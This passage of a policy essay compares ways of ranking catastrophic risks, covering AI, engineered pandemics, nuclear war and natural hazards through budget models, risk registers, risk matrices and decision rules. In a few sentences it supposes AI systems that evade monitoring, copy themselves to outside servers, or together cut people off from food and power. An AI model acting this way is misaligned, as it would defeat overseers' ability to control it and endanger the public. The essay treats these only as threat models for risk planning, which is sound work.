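Nielsen doubts that developers' efforts to make AI systems refuse dangerous requests can protect the world for long, because armies and enthusiasts will want systems without such limits. He cites an experiment in which a few hundred dollars of extra training made an openly available model far more helpful in generating pandemic agents. He adds that research on making AI obedient also makes it easier to sell, so it may lead to dangerous abilities sooner. He would put more effort into tools and institutions that prevent knowledge from being used to cause a catastrophe, such as control of DNA-synthesis equipment.

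One reader of the essay raised two good objections. The first was that a well-designed superintelligence could refuse to develop technologies that human institutions can't manage. The second was that AI might not need any recipe to cause a catastrophe. If AI systems ran ordinary robots and most infrastructure, they could together cut people off from food and power. Who has control would then matter a great deal, and screening DNA wouldn't help.

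The evidence on Nielsen's practical claims is mixed. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed texts on dangerous biology from the data before training small models. The models then resisted extensive retraining on such texts, so safeguards can be harder to remove than Nielsen suggests. But the models could still use dangerous information if it was in the prompt. The low success rate in the novice trial also suggests that knowledge alone doesn't give beginners much power. None of this tests Nielsen's main claim, which is about systems far more capable than those of 2025.

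Sotos and Nielsen disagree about how much superintelligence matters, but both would put controls on dangerous biological tools. A funder can therefore support DNA screening without deciding who is right. The funder still has to decide how much to spend on keeping AI systems under control, which Sotos and Nielsen may both undervalue.

### Counting shared events once

An AI-assisted pandemic is both a biological risk and an AI risk. Suppose that over some period there is a 2 percent chance of an AI catastrophe without a pathogen, a 1 percent chance of an engineered pandemic without AI, and a 1.5 percent chance of an engineered pandemic that AI made possible. These figures are invented, and the three events can't happen together. The office for AI reports a risk of 3.5 percent and the office for biosecurity reports 2.5 percent. An official who adds the reports gets 6 percent, but the true total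 is 4.5 percent because both offices counted the AI-assisted pandemic.

The offices could also make the opposite mistake and leave out the shared cases, if each assumed the other was responsible for them. Using published forecasts doesn't always prevent either error. If the XPT's biorisk experts had AI-released pathogens in mind, as Williams suggested they might, adding their estimate to the AI experts' estimate would count some futures twice.

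The official can avoid this by listing separate causal routes and counting each route once. Benefits can be double-counted too. In the example, DNA screening that stopped half of all engineered pandemics would reduce the total by 1.25 points, 0.75 of them from AI-assisted cases. Safeguards that reliably kept AI from helping attackers would prevent 1.5 points on their own, but only 0.75 points once screening was in place. Two teams that evaluated these measures separately would claim a total of 2.75 points, but the measures together would prevent only 2 points.

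Martin and Pindyck show how to include such measures in their model. They divide each danger into the part a policy would prevent and the part it would leave. If one policy would prevent some nuclear attacks and some biological attacks, they treat the preventable attacks of both kinds as a single catastrophe. The official then compares policies by everything each would prevent, whichever technology is involved.

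Robots make the division even less clear. A hostile AI system with no access to machines might have to persuade or hire people to act for it, while a system that controls delivery vehicles, factory robots and drones could act directly. Restricting weapons that choose their own targets might therefore reduce both the risk from war and the harm a runaway AI system could do, while improving the software in those weapons could increase both. AI can also reduce risks from the other technologies, for example by speeding up vaccine design or helping defenders find drones.

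Separate catastrophes can share a cause. A war between major powers, for example, could make drone attacks, the release of pathogens and careless use of AI more likely in the same year. Martin and Pindyck assume that catastrophes arrive independently, which can understate the harm. Suppose two catastrophes each have a 10 percent chance of halving consumption. The chance of both happening is 1 percent if they are independent and 10 percent if they always happen together. The welfare formula used earlier gives an average welfare of −1.21 in the independent case and −1.30 when they happen together. Welfare is lower when they happen together, even though the average loss of consumption is smaller, because the worst outcome, with three-quarters of consumption gone, is ten times as likely.

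### How much to spend on AI

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) considers how large the budget for reducing AI risk should be. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth about $100,000 per person. That is more than annual gross domestic product (GDP) per person, about $85,000. If society can spread the cost over 10 or 20 years, it might be willing to pay 5 to 10 percent of GDP each year, assuming the money removes the danger.

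His full model allows for less effective spending. In the baseline case, AI has a one-time 1 percent chance of killing everyone after ten years. Spending can eliminate at most half of that risk, and a year's GDP would eliminate a quarter of it. The baseline also assumes that risk aversion is 2 and that people give no weight to future generations. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which reduces the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent.

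Jones also gives a rough test for whether any spending is worthwhile. Multiply the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate by the number of years, and then by the willingness to pay to eliminate all of the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. If the result is below 1, the best budget is zero. In the baseline case it is

0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3

The result would fall to 0.3 if the risk were 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, or if the spending were only a tenth as effective.

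Since nobody knows the right values, Jones ran 10 million simulations with the risk between 0 and 2 percent and wide ranges for most of the other inputs. The best budget averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in about 65 percent of simulations and zero in about a third. Gilson (2026) reports that 1 percent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year, and quotes Jones as saying the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

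How much spending is justified depends on whose forecast is used and when the risk falls. The XPT's median forecasts of extinction from AI, spread evenly over the century, come to about 0.4 percent per decade for the AI experts and 0.05 percent for the superforecasters. With Jones's other baseline values, the experts' figure justifies spending 5 to 6 percent of GDP, while the superforecasters' justifies no spending. If the superforecasters' whole 0.38 percent risk fell within the next decade, the budget would be about 5 percent of GDP.

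A budget of exactly zero is probably an artifact of the model. The first measures that a government pays for may be far cheaper and more effective than the average one, and the curve Jones uses doesn't allow for that. His weakest input is the effectiveness of spending. Nobody has measured how much of the risk spending a year's GDP would remove, and it isn't clear that AI safety researchers could use even 1 percent of GDP well. The calculation is a good reason to think the current budget might be far too small, but it doesn't establish that 8 percent is the right one.

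Ignoring future generations makes the estimate conservative. If people cared about a future population as large as today's, with each person's remaining life worth twice as much, the baseline budget would rise to 29.5 percent. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending on nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They add that democratic governments can't give very great weight to the far future, because doing so would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today.

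In an earlier paper, *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Jones asked how much risk people should accept in exchange for much faster economic growth. He found that fairly large risks could be worth taking if AI also reduced deaths from other causes. The later paper is consistent with this because it assumes that people will develop AI anyway and covers only how much to spend on making it safer. Someone could accept the later paper and still object to developing AI. A commentary on the earlier paper, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, finds that the case for accepting a high risk is weaker if the economy can also grow without advanced AI.

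Jones counts an AI-designed virus as an AI risk, so a biosecurity office that used his method might budget for the same virus again. Other existential risks enter his model only by making the future less certain, which is reasonable if those risks are small. But suppose an official used his baseline case for three separate dangers, each with a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. Three separate calculations would give 15.8 percent of GDP each, or 47 percent in total. If the official calculated all three together, the best budget would be about 10 percent each, or 31 percent in total, because every dollar spent on one danger makes the next dollar harder to give up.

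## Attempts to compare unlike hazards

Jones, Martin and Pindyck could calculate joint budgets only because they had already put every danger on one scale. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which has to divide its money among terrorism, pandemics, floods and earthquakes, tried to build such a scale for practical use. Congress asked for an outside review of the department's methods, which the National Research Council published as *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010).

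DHS was working toward integrated risk analysis, which would use a single metric for all hazards. The council's committee advised against this and recommended comparative risk analysis, which only sets the hazards side by side. The committee concluded that a common metric for widely different risks was "likely to be inaccurate or misleading" given the methods available, and that no single indicator could meaningfully combine terrorist attacks and natural disasters.

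### Why one metric failed

DHS often calculated risk as threat × vulnerability × consequence. For a flood, the threat is the chance that a river reaches a certain height, the vulnerability is the chance that the levee then fails, and the consequence is the damage. Multiplying them works reasonably well because the chance of high water does not depend on how weak the levee is.

Terrorists respond to new defenses, which can make the formula wrong. In an invented example, two stadiums each have a 1 percent chance of being attacked, half of all attacks succeed, and a successful attack kills 1,000 people. The expected loss is 5 deaths at each stadium, or 10 in total. If new guards at one stadium cut the success rate there to 10 percent, the formula gives a new total of 6. But if the attackers switch to the other stadium, its chance of attack doubles and the total is still 10. The formula can also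 overstate the remaining risk, because guards might persuade the attackers to give up altogether. The National Research Council warned of both errors.

The same problem affects biological attacks and drone warfare, because attackers can study the defenses. It could also affect AI systems that evade monitoring, in which case a safeguard's success rate in tests might be a poor guide to its success in use.

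Analysts of natural hazards also have far more data. Even so, the National Research Council noted that mature risk assessments are often uncertain by a factor of 3 to 10 or more. It cited the defense advisory group JASON, which held that nobody can validate a model of attacks that have never happened and that nobody should rely on an unvalidated model.

This difficulty also arises with some natural disasters. The committee described how an earthquake could break the old levees of California's Sacramento–San Joaquin delta and let in seawater, and Los Angeles could then lose a major source of fresh water for nine months. Because nothing like this has happened before, analysts face many of the same problems as with terrorism. An AI accident without any attacker would presumably be just as hard to model.

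The consequences were also hard to measure in one unit. In 1995 a bomb in Oklahoma City killed 168 people, and a heat wave in Chicago killed about 600 in five days. Many Americans remember where they were when they heard of the bombing, but few remember the heat wave. DHS mostly counted deaths, physical damage and direct economic losses, which left out the fear and social disruption that may be what terrorists want most. Banks can add up unlike risks by measuring them all as the money they would need to survive the worst losses. The committee found no equivalent measure for DHS.

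Some of the numbers DHS produced looked much more exact than they were. In one demonstration, made-up security improvements in Chicago raised a protection index from 52.48 to 68.78, and officials reported this as a 31.06 percent decrease in vulnerability. The committee could not tell what had fallen by 31 percent. It noted that if the index were accurate only to within 20 percent, the true values could be 63 before the improvements and 55 after them, which would reverse the result.

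When the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), part of DHS, needed a formula for distributing grants, it lacked the staff to assess every applicant's vulnerability, so it set vulnerability to 1 for all of them. It usually gave threat a weight of only 20 percent, and population dominated the rest. The committee concluded that FEMA was roughly using population as a substitute for risk. That may be a defensible way to distribute money, but readers would not have guessed it from the term "risk-based" alone.

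### The bioterrorism model

DHS had a separate model that ranked biological agents by the risk of a terrorist attack, and published new results every two years from 2006. A 2008 National Research Council review said officials should not base decisions on the model until DHS had corrected its faults. The 2010 committee found only incremental changes to the model and had "serious doubts" about its usefulness and reliability.

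The model needed more expert estimates than the few people who knew the subject could supply. It treated attackers' choices as fixed probabilities. It was so complicated that only the contractor that developed it could run it.

The federal office that buys vaccines and drugs against biological attacks declined to rely on the 2006 and 2008 results. It had received a document without the software or the underlying data, so its staff could not change the assumptions. For example, they wanted to group all attacks that would leave people needing help to breathe, because the same preparations might work for several agents. A DHS representative told the committee that other users, including the Department of Defense, were satisfied, but the committee thought the objections were valid.

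These complaints are partly about one badly documented model, and a better model might avoid some of them. The shortage of knowledge about attackers is harder to fix. If DHS could not reliably rank biological agents against one another, it was probably not ready to rank them as a group against earthquakes.

### Comparing precautions instead of hazards

The committee made an exception for analyses that compare precautions. Analysts can use one model to assess several ways of reducing risk, even ones that reduce different risks, much as a buyer can look for the cheapest way to meet a list of requirements.

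Suppose a city wants to be able to treat 2,000 extra patients after an anthrax attack and to trace a new flu outbreak within three days. Separate programs would cost $40 million and $30 million, while a joint program with shared laboratories and staff would meet both targets for $50 million. The city can choose the joint program without deciding whether anthrax or flu is the greater danger, or how many flu deaths are as bad as one anthrax death.

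Some evidence suggests that such shared benefits exist. The number of epidemiologists and other specialists hired through federal preparedness grants doubled between 2001 and 2006, and health departments that received the grants became better at handling sudden emergencies of all kinds. Hospitals with bioterrorism preparedness grants reported that they could also cope better with ordinary disasters.

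The method depends on someone having set the targets. If the city could afford to meet only one target, it would have to compare anthrax and flu. Precautions against the three technologies also overlap less than precautions against two diseases. Disease surveillance helps against any outbreak, including one that an AI system made possible, but it doesn't help against an AI agent that has copied itself to outside servers.

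### RAND's six hazards

In 2022 Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which required DHS and FEMA to coordinate an assessment of the worst dangers over the next 30 years. The agencies turned to RAND, a nonprofit research organization. RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* covers AI, asteroids and comets, climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes, and estimates their likelihood only "where feasible".

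Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) chose not to compare hazards mainly by probability because doing so, they wrote, "would submerge more information than it would reveal". The evidence for many of the probabilities is thin, and they doubted that surveying experts would help much with dangers that are very new or poorly understood. The hazards also arise in very different ways. An asteroid follows an orbit that astronomers can calculate, while the risk of nuclear war can change with a few people's decisions.

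Instead, they asked how each hazard could cause a catastrophe, what the effects would be, what people could do about it and how good the evidence was. They considered four kinds of effect separately: deaths, damage to ecosystems, disruption of economies and governments, and loss of human capabilities such as health and control over one's surroundings. They did this partly so that people with different moral views could use the assessment, whether they prioritize future generations or people suffering now.

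The table summarizes what Willis and colleagues concluded.

| Hazard | Likelihood | Quality of evidence | Risk over the next decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Deeply uncertain | Little data and little rigorous modeling | Increasing, but by an unknown amount |
| Severe pandemic | No single estimate | Strong evidence that natural pandemics will increase, little about accidents or engineered pathogens | Increasing |
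| Nuclear war | Published estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% | Direct effects well understood, indirect effects less so | Increasing |
| Climate change | Less than 1% for warming above 4°C | Good for near-term temperatures, weaker for later decades | Increasing |
| Asteroid or comet | About once in 10 million years for an object 3 km across | Geological record and astronomical observation | Constant or decreasing |
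| Supervolcano | About once in 15,000 years | Clear evidence of past eruptions, but incomplete records | Constant |

Willis and colleagues are not quite consistent about the trend in AI risk. They list the risk as increasing in one place but write elsewhere that the uncertainties make any change hard to determine.

They describe AI mainly as something that makes other dangers worse, including nuclear war and pandemics, because it has no physical effect of its own. People could misuse it, or it could fail in ways that are hard to detect and correct. They also accept that it might disempower people. They cite a 2022 survey of 559 machine-learning researchers, whose median estimate was a 5 percent chance that advanced AI's long-run effect would be extremely bad, but they treat this as a measure of opinion in the field. AI is the only hazard for which they list no ways to improve response and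 recovery, because they consider the possible pathways too uncertain. That seems too pessimistic. Gruetzemacher's plans for isolating a runaway system are untested, but they show that people can prepare for at least some of those pathways.

Willis and colleagues are more specific about engineered pandemics. They list five steps in a biological attack, from acquiring the pathogen to releasing it, and failure at any of them would probably stop the attacker. States and some skilled individuals already face few barriers of knowledge or equipment, so the main limit may be that they don't want to attack. Willis and colleagues think a modestly skilled attacker could probably make people ill with a modified pathogen. It is much less certain that the attacker could make one that keeps spreading from person to person, because scientists don't fully understand how a virus's genes determine its behavior,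 and the virus would keep changing after its release. Willis and colleagues expect researchers to overcome many of these obstacles within about 30 years.

They still report other people's probabilities, and the gaps between those estimates show why they were reluctant to rely on them. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie put the risk of extinction from biological warfare at 5 in 10 million a year, or about 1 in 20,000 over a century. Ord's 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics is more than 600 times as high, though it also covers accidents and outcomes short of extinction.

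Willis and colleagues also chart examples of the hazards by the quality of the evidence and the geographic extent of the harm. Officials can use the chart to compare how much is known about each hazard. When the evidence is good, they can write detailed plans, and when it is poor, they can pay for research and choose plans that don't depend on one forecast. The chart doesn't measure how bad a hazard is, so it doesn't show whether they should spend more on AI or on pandemics.

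Willis and colleagues do not cover robotics separately. The Act refers to "emerging technologies" in general, and they chose to concentrate on AI and synthetic biology, placing synthetic biology under pandemics. Their work therefore offers little help to an official comparing drone swarms with engineered viruses.

The Act defines existential risk as the potential for human extinction, as Pielke (2024) explains in *Global Existential Risks*, a response published two weeks after the assessment. If people survived but permanently lost control of their institutions to AI systems, the event would therefore count as a global catastrophe at most.

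RAND has also published *U.S. Adults’ Perceptions of Six Possible Global Threats and Hazards*, about how Americans see the same six dangers. The government has meanwhile returned to the idea of a common measure. In March 2025 President Trump ordered officials to draw up a national risk register that would quantify natural and malicious threats to infrastructure and help set federal budget priorities. The National Research Council had called much the same combination impractical in 2010.

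### The British register

Britain's national risk register, first published in 2008, puts very different dangers on one chart. The January 2025 edition covers 89 risks. For each, officials and outside experts describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario", meaning the worst plausible version after excluding highly unlikely ones. They then score its likelihood and impact from 1 to 5.

The likelihood bands are below 0.2 percent, 0.2 to 1 percent, 1 to 5 percent, 5 to 25 percent, and above 25 percent. Officials look two years ahead for malicious acts and five years ahead for everything else. For malicious acts, they consider whether anyone intends an attack and is capable of it, and how vulnerable the targets are. The impact score combines harms including deaths, economic cost, damage to essential services and environmental damage. The top band for deaths is more than 1,000.

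The register puts a pandemic in the highest impact band, with a likelihood of 5 to 25 percent. It puts a large chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack in the same band but at a lower likelihood. The chart has no separate entry for a deliberately engineered pandemic. AI isn't on the chart because the government treats it as a chronic risk, a long-term problem that can make many emergencies worse. The *Chronic Risks Analysis* (2025) covers such risks.

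The register is useful for planning because different emergencies can fill the same hospitals or cut off the same power supply, and local officials can prepare for those effects without knowing the cause. But its method leaves out much of what matters for catastrophes. The scenarios exclude highly unlikely versions of each emergency by design. The top impact band has no upper limit, so the pandemic scenario, with up to 840,000 deaths in Britain, gets the same score for deaths as an event that kills 1,001 people.

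### How a matrix can get the order wrong

Charts of this kind, called risk matrices, can put two hazards in the wrong order because they divide likelihood and impact into bands. Suppose one hazard has a 4.9 percent chance of killing 900 people and another has a 5.1 percent chance of killing 300. Under the British system, both fall in the same impact band for deaths, between 201 and 1,000, but the second gets a higher likelihood score. The second therefore ranks above the first, although its expected loss is about 15 deaths, compared with about 44 for the first.

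The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that the problem is not limited to unlucky cases near a boundary. In an example with the same structure as one of his, a four-square matrix divides likelihood at 50 percent and losses at $50 million, and no loss can exceed $100 million. A hazard is low risk if it is below both lines, medium if it is above one, and high if it is above both.

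| Hazard | Likelihood | Loss | Rating | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | $35 million | Low | $14 million |
| B | 65% | $10 million | Medium | $6.5 million |

The matrix ranks B above A, but A's expected loss is more than twice as large. If the likelihood in percent and the loss in millions of dollars add up to 75 for every hazard on the list, as they do for A and B, then every hazard rated low has an expected loss of at least $12.5 million and every hazard rated medium has less. Someone who used the matrix to choose between the two groups would always choose the wrong one, and would do better choosing at random. The error occurs because the more harmful hazards on the list are less likely. This pattern is common in disasters, since small ones far outnumber large ones.

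Cox also proved a limit on how a risk matrix can rate tail risks. Suppose a matrix colors its squares from green for the lowest risks to red for the highest, and every hazard in a red square must have a larger expected loss than every hazard in a green one. Then no square in the lowest likelihood row can be red, however severe the harm. Every square in that row includes hazards with a probability of almost zero, and their expected loss is also almost zero, which is less than that of some hazards in the green squares.

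An analyst must therefore break the rule or accept that the least likely catastrophes will never be rated red, whatever their impact. Neither choice works well for a danger such as mirror bacteria. In the British register, the square for the lowest likelihood and the highest impact could contain both a one in a billion chance of 1,001 deaths and a one in 1,000 chance of the whole population dying. The expected loss is about one millionth of a death for the first and about 69,000 deaths for the second.

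Risk matrices are still reasonable for a first sorting, especially when the hazards differ greatly in risk. Officials with only rough estimates may also prefer broad bands to falsely precise numbers. Cox's results assume that expected loss is the right measure, which people who especially fear large disasters would dispute. But a matrix that misorders hazards with known probabilities and losses can hardly be trusted to rank hazards of similar risk when those figures are unknown.

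### What the colors rest on

The Torino scale, a color scale that astronomers adopted in 1999, works better. It gives each asteroid or comet a number from 0 to 10 and one of five colors, based on the chance that the object will hit the Earth and the energy it would release. Level 10 means a certain collision that could cause a global climate catastrophe.

In January 2025 the asteroid 2024 YR4 reached level 3 on the Torino scale. Its estimated chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 rose to about 3 percent in February. Further observations refined the orbit, and by the end of that month the asteroid was back at level 0. Anyone with the same observations could have checked the change.

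Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger proposed a similar scale for all the largest dangers in *Global catastrophic and existential risks communication scale* (2018). It assigns each danger one of six colors based on its probability over the next century, where estimates exist. Users can adjust the color for severity and other factors, and each color corresponds to a level of preventive effort. Turchin and Denkenberger rated AI red and synthetic biology orange. Nanotechnology and full-scale nuclear war were also orange, while natural pandemics, supervolcanoes and global warming were yellow, and asteroids were green.

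A funder can understand this list in a few seconds, as intended. It also ranks AI as a greater danger than engineered pathogens, as Ord and the XPT forecasters do. But this agreement adds little support for the ranking, because all three rest largely on the opinions of informed people, many of whom have read one another's work.

The green for asteroids comes from telescope observations and the red for AI from disputed judgment, but the colors don't show this difference. The gap between the XPT's experts and superforecasters on AI is large enough that it could easily change a color, and no observation comparable to a new orbit would show which group was right. Turchin and Denkenberger's scale would be more informative if each color came with a grade for its evidence, like those that Willis and colleagues gave. AI would then be red with poor evidence, and asteroids green with good evidence.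 A funder would at least know that the AI rating could change a great deal.

### The case for integrated assessment

Seth Baum and Anthony Barrett, who founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, argue in *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk* (2018) for one study that covers all the major dangers and the opportunities to reduce them, because the final purpose is to decide what to do. They use "integrated" more broadly than the National Research Council does. Their sense includes combining several fields of research, and it doesn't depend on reducing everything to one number at the start.

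One reason for such a study is that dangers affect each other. In a 2013 paper with Timothy Maher and Jacob Haqq-Misra, Baum described a society that cools the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. If a war or a pandemic stopped the spraying, temperatures would rise quickly when people were least able to adapt. Specialists who studied the spraying, the war and the pandemic separately could all miss this combined danger.

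Another reason to compare unlike hazards is that a precaution against one can increase or reduce others. For example, a country that races to build AI for vaccine design might lower the risk from pandemics while raising the risk of losing control of AI. An official has to weigh the two risks against each other to judge whether the trade-off is worthwhile.

The need to divide budgets is perhaps the best reason to convert hazards to a common measure. If analysts refuse to provide one, officials will divide the money by habit, lobbying or something easy to count, as FEMA did with population. Martin and Pindyck's result that projects can't always be judged one at a time also supports using a common measure, at least for very large programs.

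The National Research Council replies that a bad measure can be worse than none, because people trust numbers. The case of the Chicago index supports this. So does the bioterrorism model, whose users could not see the assumptions they relied on.

The interaction between dangers is a strong argument for studying them together, but such a study does not need a common unit of harm. Analysts can map how a war might lead to careless use of AI without deciding how many deaths equal a loss of political control. An assessment by Willis and colleagues uses no common unit, yet it treats interactions among hazards as one of the main influences on total risk. The budget argument does require some comparison. An analyst could publish several rankings under different assumptions, alongside separate figures for deaths, money and lasting damage. The National Research Council made a similar recommendation,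 that analysts who combine several kinds of harm always report the separate estimates too.

### Letting groups rank the hazards

People can also rank hazards by discussing them, without a formula for combining the harms. *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks* (2001), by Keith Florig and colleagues, describes a method for this that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed around 2000. Their test case was an invented middle school with 22 hazards, such as accidents on the way to school and infectious disease. Each hazard had a short summary sheet listing the expected deaths and injuries, the uncertainty in those figures, and qualities such as how well scientists understood the hazard and how much control people had over it.

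Participants read the sheets and ranked the hazards on their own. They then stated how much weight they gave each quality, and the researchers calculated the ranking those weights implied. If the two rankings differed, the participant could reconsider either one. Small groups then discussed the hazards and agreed on a joint ranking. Finally, each person ranked the hazards again in private, so that people who had given way to the group could return to their own view.

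The researchers designed the method for ordinary citizens, but the largest early test involved 218 professional risk managers. In the second part of the study, also published in 2001, Kara Morgan and colleagues found that the direct and calculated rankings were reasonably consistent. Participants' rankings became more alike during the exercise, and most participants were satisfied with the result. Their private rankings still varied at the end, so they had not needed to resolve all their differences to reach a group ranking.

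Russell Lundberg and Henry Willis, who later led RAND's assessment, tried the method with members of the public in *Deliberative Risk Ranking to Inform Homeland Security Strategic Planning* (2016). The ten hazards were much less alike than those at the school and included hurricanes, pandemic flu, oil spills, cyberattacks, anthrax attacks and a terrorist nuclear explosion. According to Willis and colleagues, the qualities that matter for such hazards include deaths, economic damage, disruption of government, predictability and uncertainty. So people can produce a considered ranking of natural disasters, accidents and attacks, even though the National Research Council found no sound way to calculate one.

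This is good evidence that hazards with unlike consequences can be compared, but weaker evidence that the rankings are right. Everyone in a group reads the same sheets, so an error in a sheet affects all of them. Greater agreement may also partly reflect social pressure, and a group with different members might weigh the same harms differently.

The sheets supplied the facts, so the groups argued mainly about how much each harm mattered. People comparing AI with engineered pathogens lack that advantage. The XPT's participants argued about the facts themselves and hardly changed their views. A sheet for AI would have to give a probability of existential catastrophe, and the published estimates are too far apart for everyone to accept one figure. Two people who agreed on how much each kind of harm mattered could still put AI at opposite ends of the list, depending on which estimate they believed.

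## Rules for choosing without agreed probabilities

Officials often have to decide whether to allow a technology before experts agree on how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. Decision theorists have proposed rules for this situation, some of which need no probabilities. But people also disagree about the more basic question of whether not knowing the probability is itself a reason to stop or to carry on.

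### Whether ignorance is a reason to go ahead

In March 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen argued that people should press ahead with AI even though nobody can foresee where it will lead. He published the essay on his blog as *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), and The Free Press reprinted it as *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023). Cowen pointed out that when printing and fossil fuels were new, nobody had any real idea what they would change. For AI he recommended "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific future, including human extinction, as a distant possibility. He also thought long arguments about the future make people too gloomy, because it is much easier to describe how a society might collapse than how all its parts would keep working together.

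Cowen also argued that stopping work on AI would not preserve the old stability. Most living Americans had known only American dominance and slow technological change, and he expected that period to end whatever anyone decided about AI. If they stopped, Americans would face upheaval anyway, without the benefits of AI and perhaps with China in the lead. He still supported AI safety research and had funded some of it. In a podcast announced in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), he added that people who worry about AI are too willing to give up freedom to reduce a risk that is far from certain.

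Scott Alexander replied on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (MR is Cowen's blog, *Marginal Revolution*). The fallacy is to argue that because nobody has any idea what will happen, everything will be fine. Alexander gave the example of astronomers spotting an alien starship, a hundred miles long, on its way to Earth. Nobody could predict what it would do, but that would be no reason to assume that everything would be fine.

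Alexander then looked for a better version of Cowen's argument and considered three. The first was that the risk is low because about a hundred major inventions have not killed everybody. He answered that one could instead count the times a more intelligent species replaced its predecessor, as happened several times in human evolution, and get a risk near 100 percent. He didn't believe that figure either, but used it to show that people have to defend their choice of comparison. The second was that extinction is only one of a hundred possible futures and so has a 1 percent chance, but anyone could halve that figure by thinking of another hundred harmless futures. The third was that people should ignore a danger until somebody proves it. Alexander recalled doctors who said early in the COVID-19 pandemic that there was no evidence of the virus spreading between people, when nobody had yet studied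 the question.

Alexander put the chance of extinction from AI at 33 percent. He also wrote that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50 percent, but this rule has the same weakness as counting futures. Someone who has no idea whether AI will kill everyone with a virus, with weapons or in some other way can't assign a probability of 50 percent to each possibility, because the total would be 150 percent.

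Alexander was right that ignorance doesn't make a probability low. But he didn't respond to Cowen's argument about the alternative, which could be sound even if the risk were high. However, Cowen said little about options between stopping and taking "the plunge". He also predicted that AI's benefits would considerably outweigh its harms and that countries would not cooperate to slow it down, although he had just said that nobody is good at such predictions. A commenter on *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential Risk* added that people can sometimes foresee a particular failure without foreseeing a technology's long-run effects. For example, engineers can tell that a reactor design might melt down without knowing what nuclear power will do to society.

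### Four rules applied to one decision

Suppose an official can let a company release a new technology to everyone, require a staged release that begins with a few users, or halt it. The technology is either benign or dangerous. This invented table gives the benefits minus the harms in each case, on a scale that everyone involved is assumed to accept.

| Option | If benign | If dangerous | Largest regret |
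|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 100 | −300 | 300 |
| Staged release | 70 | −40 | 40 |
| Halt | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Under maximin, a rule that the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, the official chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcomes are −300, −40 and 0, so the official halts the technology.

Another statistician, Leonard Savage, proposed minimax regret in 1951. Regret is the gap between what an option yields and what the best choice in hindsight would have yielded. If the technology turns out to be benign, halting it forgoes a gain of 100. If it turns out to be dangerous, proceeding yields 300 less than halting. The official chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest, which is the staged release.

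An official who has a probability can use expected value instead. If p is the probability that the technology is dangerous, the expected values are

proceed: 100 − 400p

staged release: 70 − 110p

halt: 0

Proceeding is best if p is below about 0.10, the staged release is best if p is between about 0.10 and 0.64, and halting is best if p is higher. Two advisers who put the danger at 15 percent and 60 percent could therefore recommend the same policy without settling their disagreement.

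Sometimes people can agree on a range for a probability but not on a single figure. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar at Harvard, calls this bounded uncertainty in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024). He points out that a range of 1.99 to 2 percent is hardly different from an ordinary risk, while a range of 1 to 99 percent is close to knowing nothing. One rule from theorists of imprecise probability is to calculate each option's expected value at every probability in the range and choose the option whose lowest value is highest. If p lies between 0.01 and 0.5, the lowest values are −100 for proceeding, 15 for the staged release and 0 for the halt, so the official chooses the staged release.

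In this example, only the top of the range matters. If an adviser persuaded the official to extend it from 0.5 to 0.7, the lowest value of the staged release would drop to −7 and the official would choose the halt. So the most worried expert whom the official takes seriously can decide the outcome. A less demanding rule rejects only options that are not best at any probability in the range. With the range 0.01 to 0.5, that rules out the halt, but the official still has to choose between the other two options.

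An official who knows nothing about the probabilities could also treat benign and dangerous as equally likely, which would favor the staged release. Sunstein considers this arbitrary, and the table shows why. If the official split "dangerous" into "dangerous through misuse" and "dangerous through accident" and gave all three cases equal weight, the staged release would have an expected value of about −3 and the halt would be best, even though nothing about the technology had changed.

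### What happens when one payoff changes

The rules are also sensitive to the payoffs. In each row after the first, one number in the original table is different.

| Change | Maximin | Minimax regret | Range of 0.01 to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Halt | Staged release | Staged release |
| If dangerous, the staged release yields −120 instead of −40 | Halt | Halt | Halt |
| If benign, proceeding yields 1,000 instead of 100 | Halt | Proceed | Proceed |
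| If dangerous, the halt yields −60 instead of 0 | Staged release | Staged release | Staged release |

The last row is a simple version of Cowen's argument, in which another country would develop the technology anyway, so a halt at home would not keep people safe. A staged release is then better than a halt at every probability of danger, and better than proceeding unless that probability is below about 10 percent. If Cowen was right that people can't choose stability, that is a reason not to halt AI altogether, but it justifies full speed only if going slowly also has a serious disadvantage, such as losing a race that matters.

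The row with a gain of 1,000 shows the main weakness of maximin. The official chooses the halt however large the possible benefit, because only the worst outcomes count under the rule. Sunstein gives an example in which allowing a new technology could bring net benefits of up to $2 billion a year or a loss of $10 million. An official who followed maximin would ban it to avoid a loss that society would hardly notice.

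Minimax regret takes missed gains into account, but Herman Chernoff pointed out in 1954 that adding an option can change the choice among the others even if the new option is rejected. Suppose someone adds a fourth option to the original table, a crash defense program that yields −150 if the technology is benign and 100 if it is dangerous. The official won't choose the program, since its largest regret is 250. But its gain of 100 in the dangerous case raises the regret of every other option in that case by 100. The staged release now has a largest regret of 140, while the halt's is still 100, so the official switches from the staged release to the halt.

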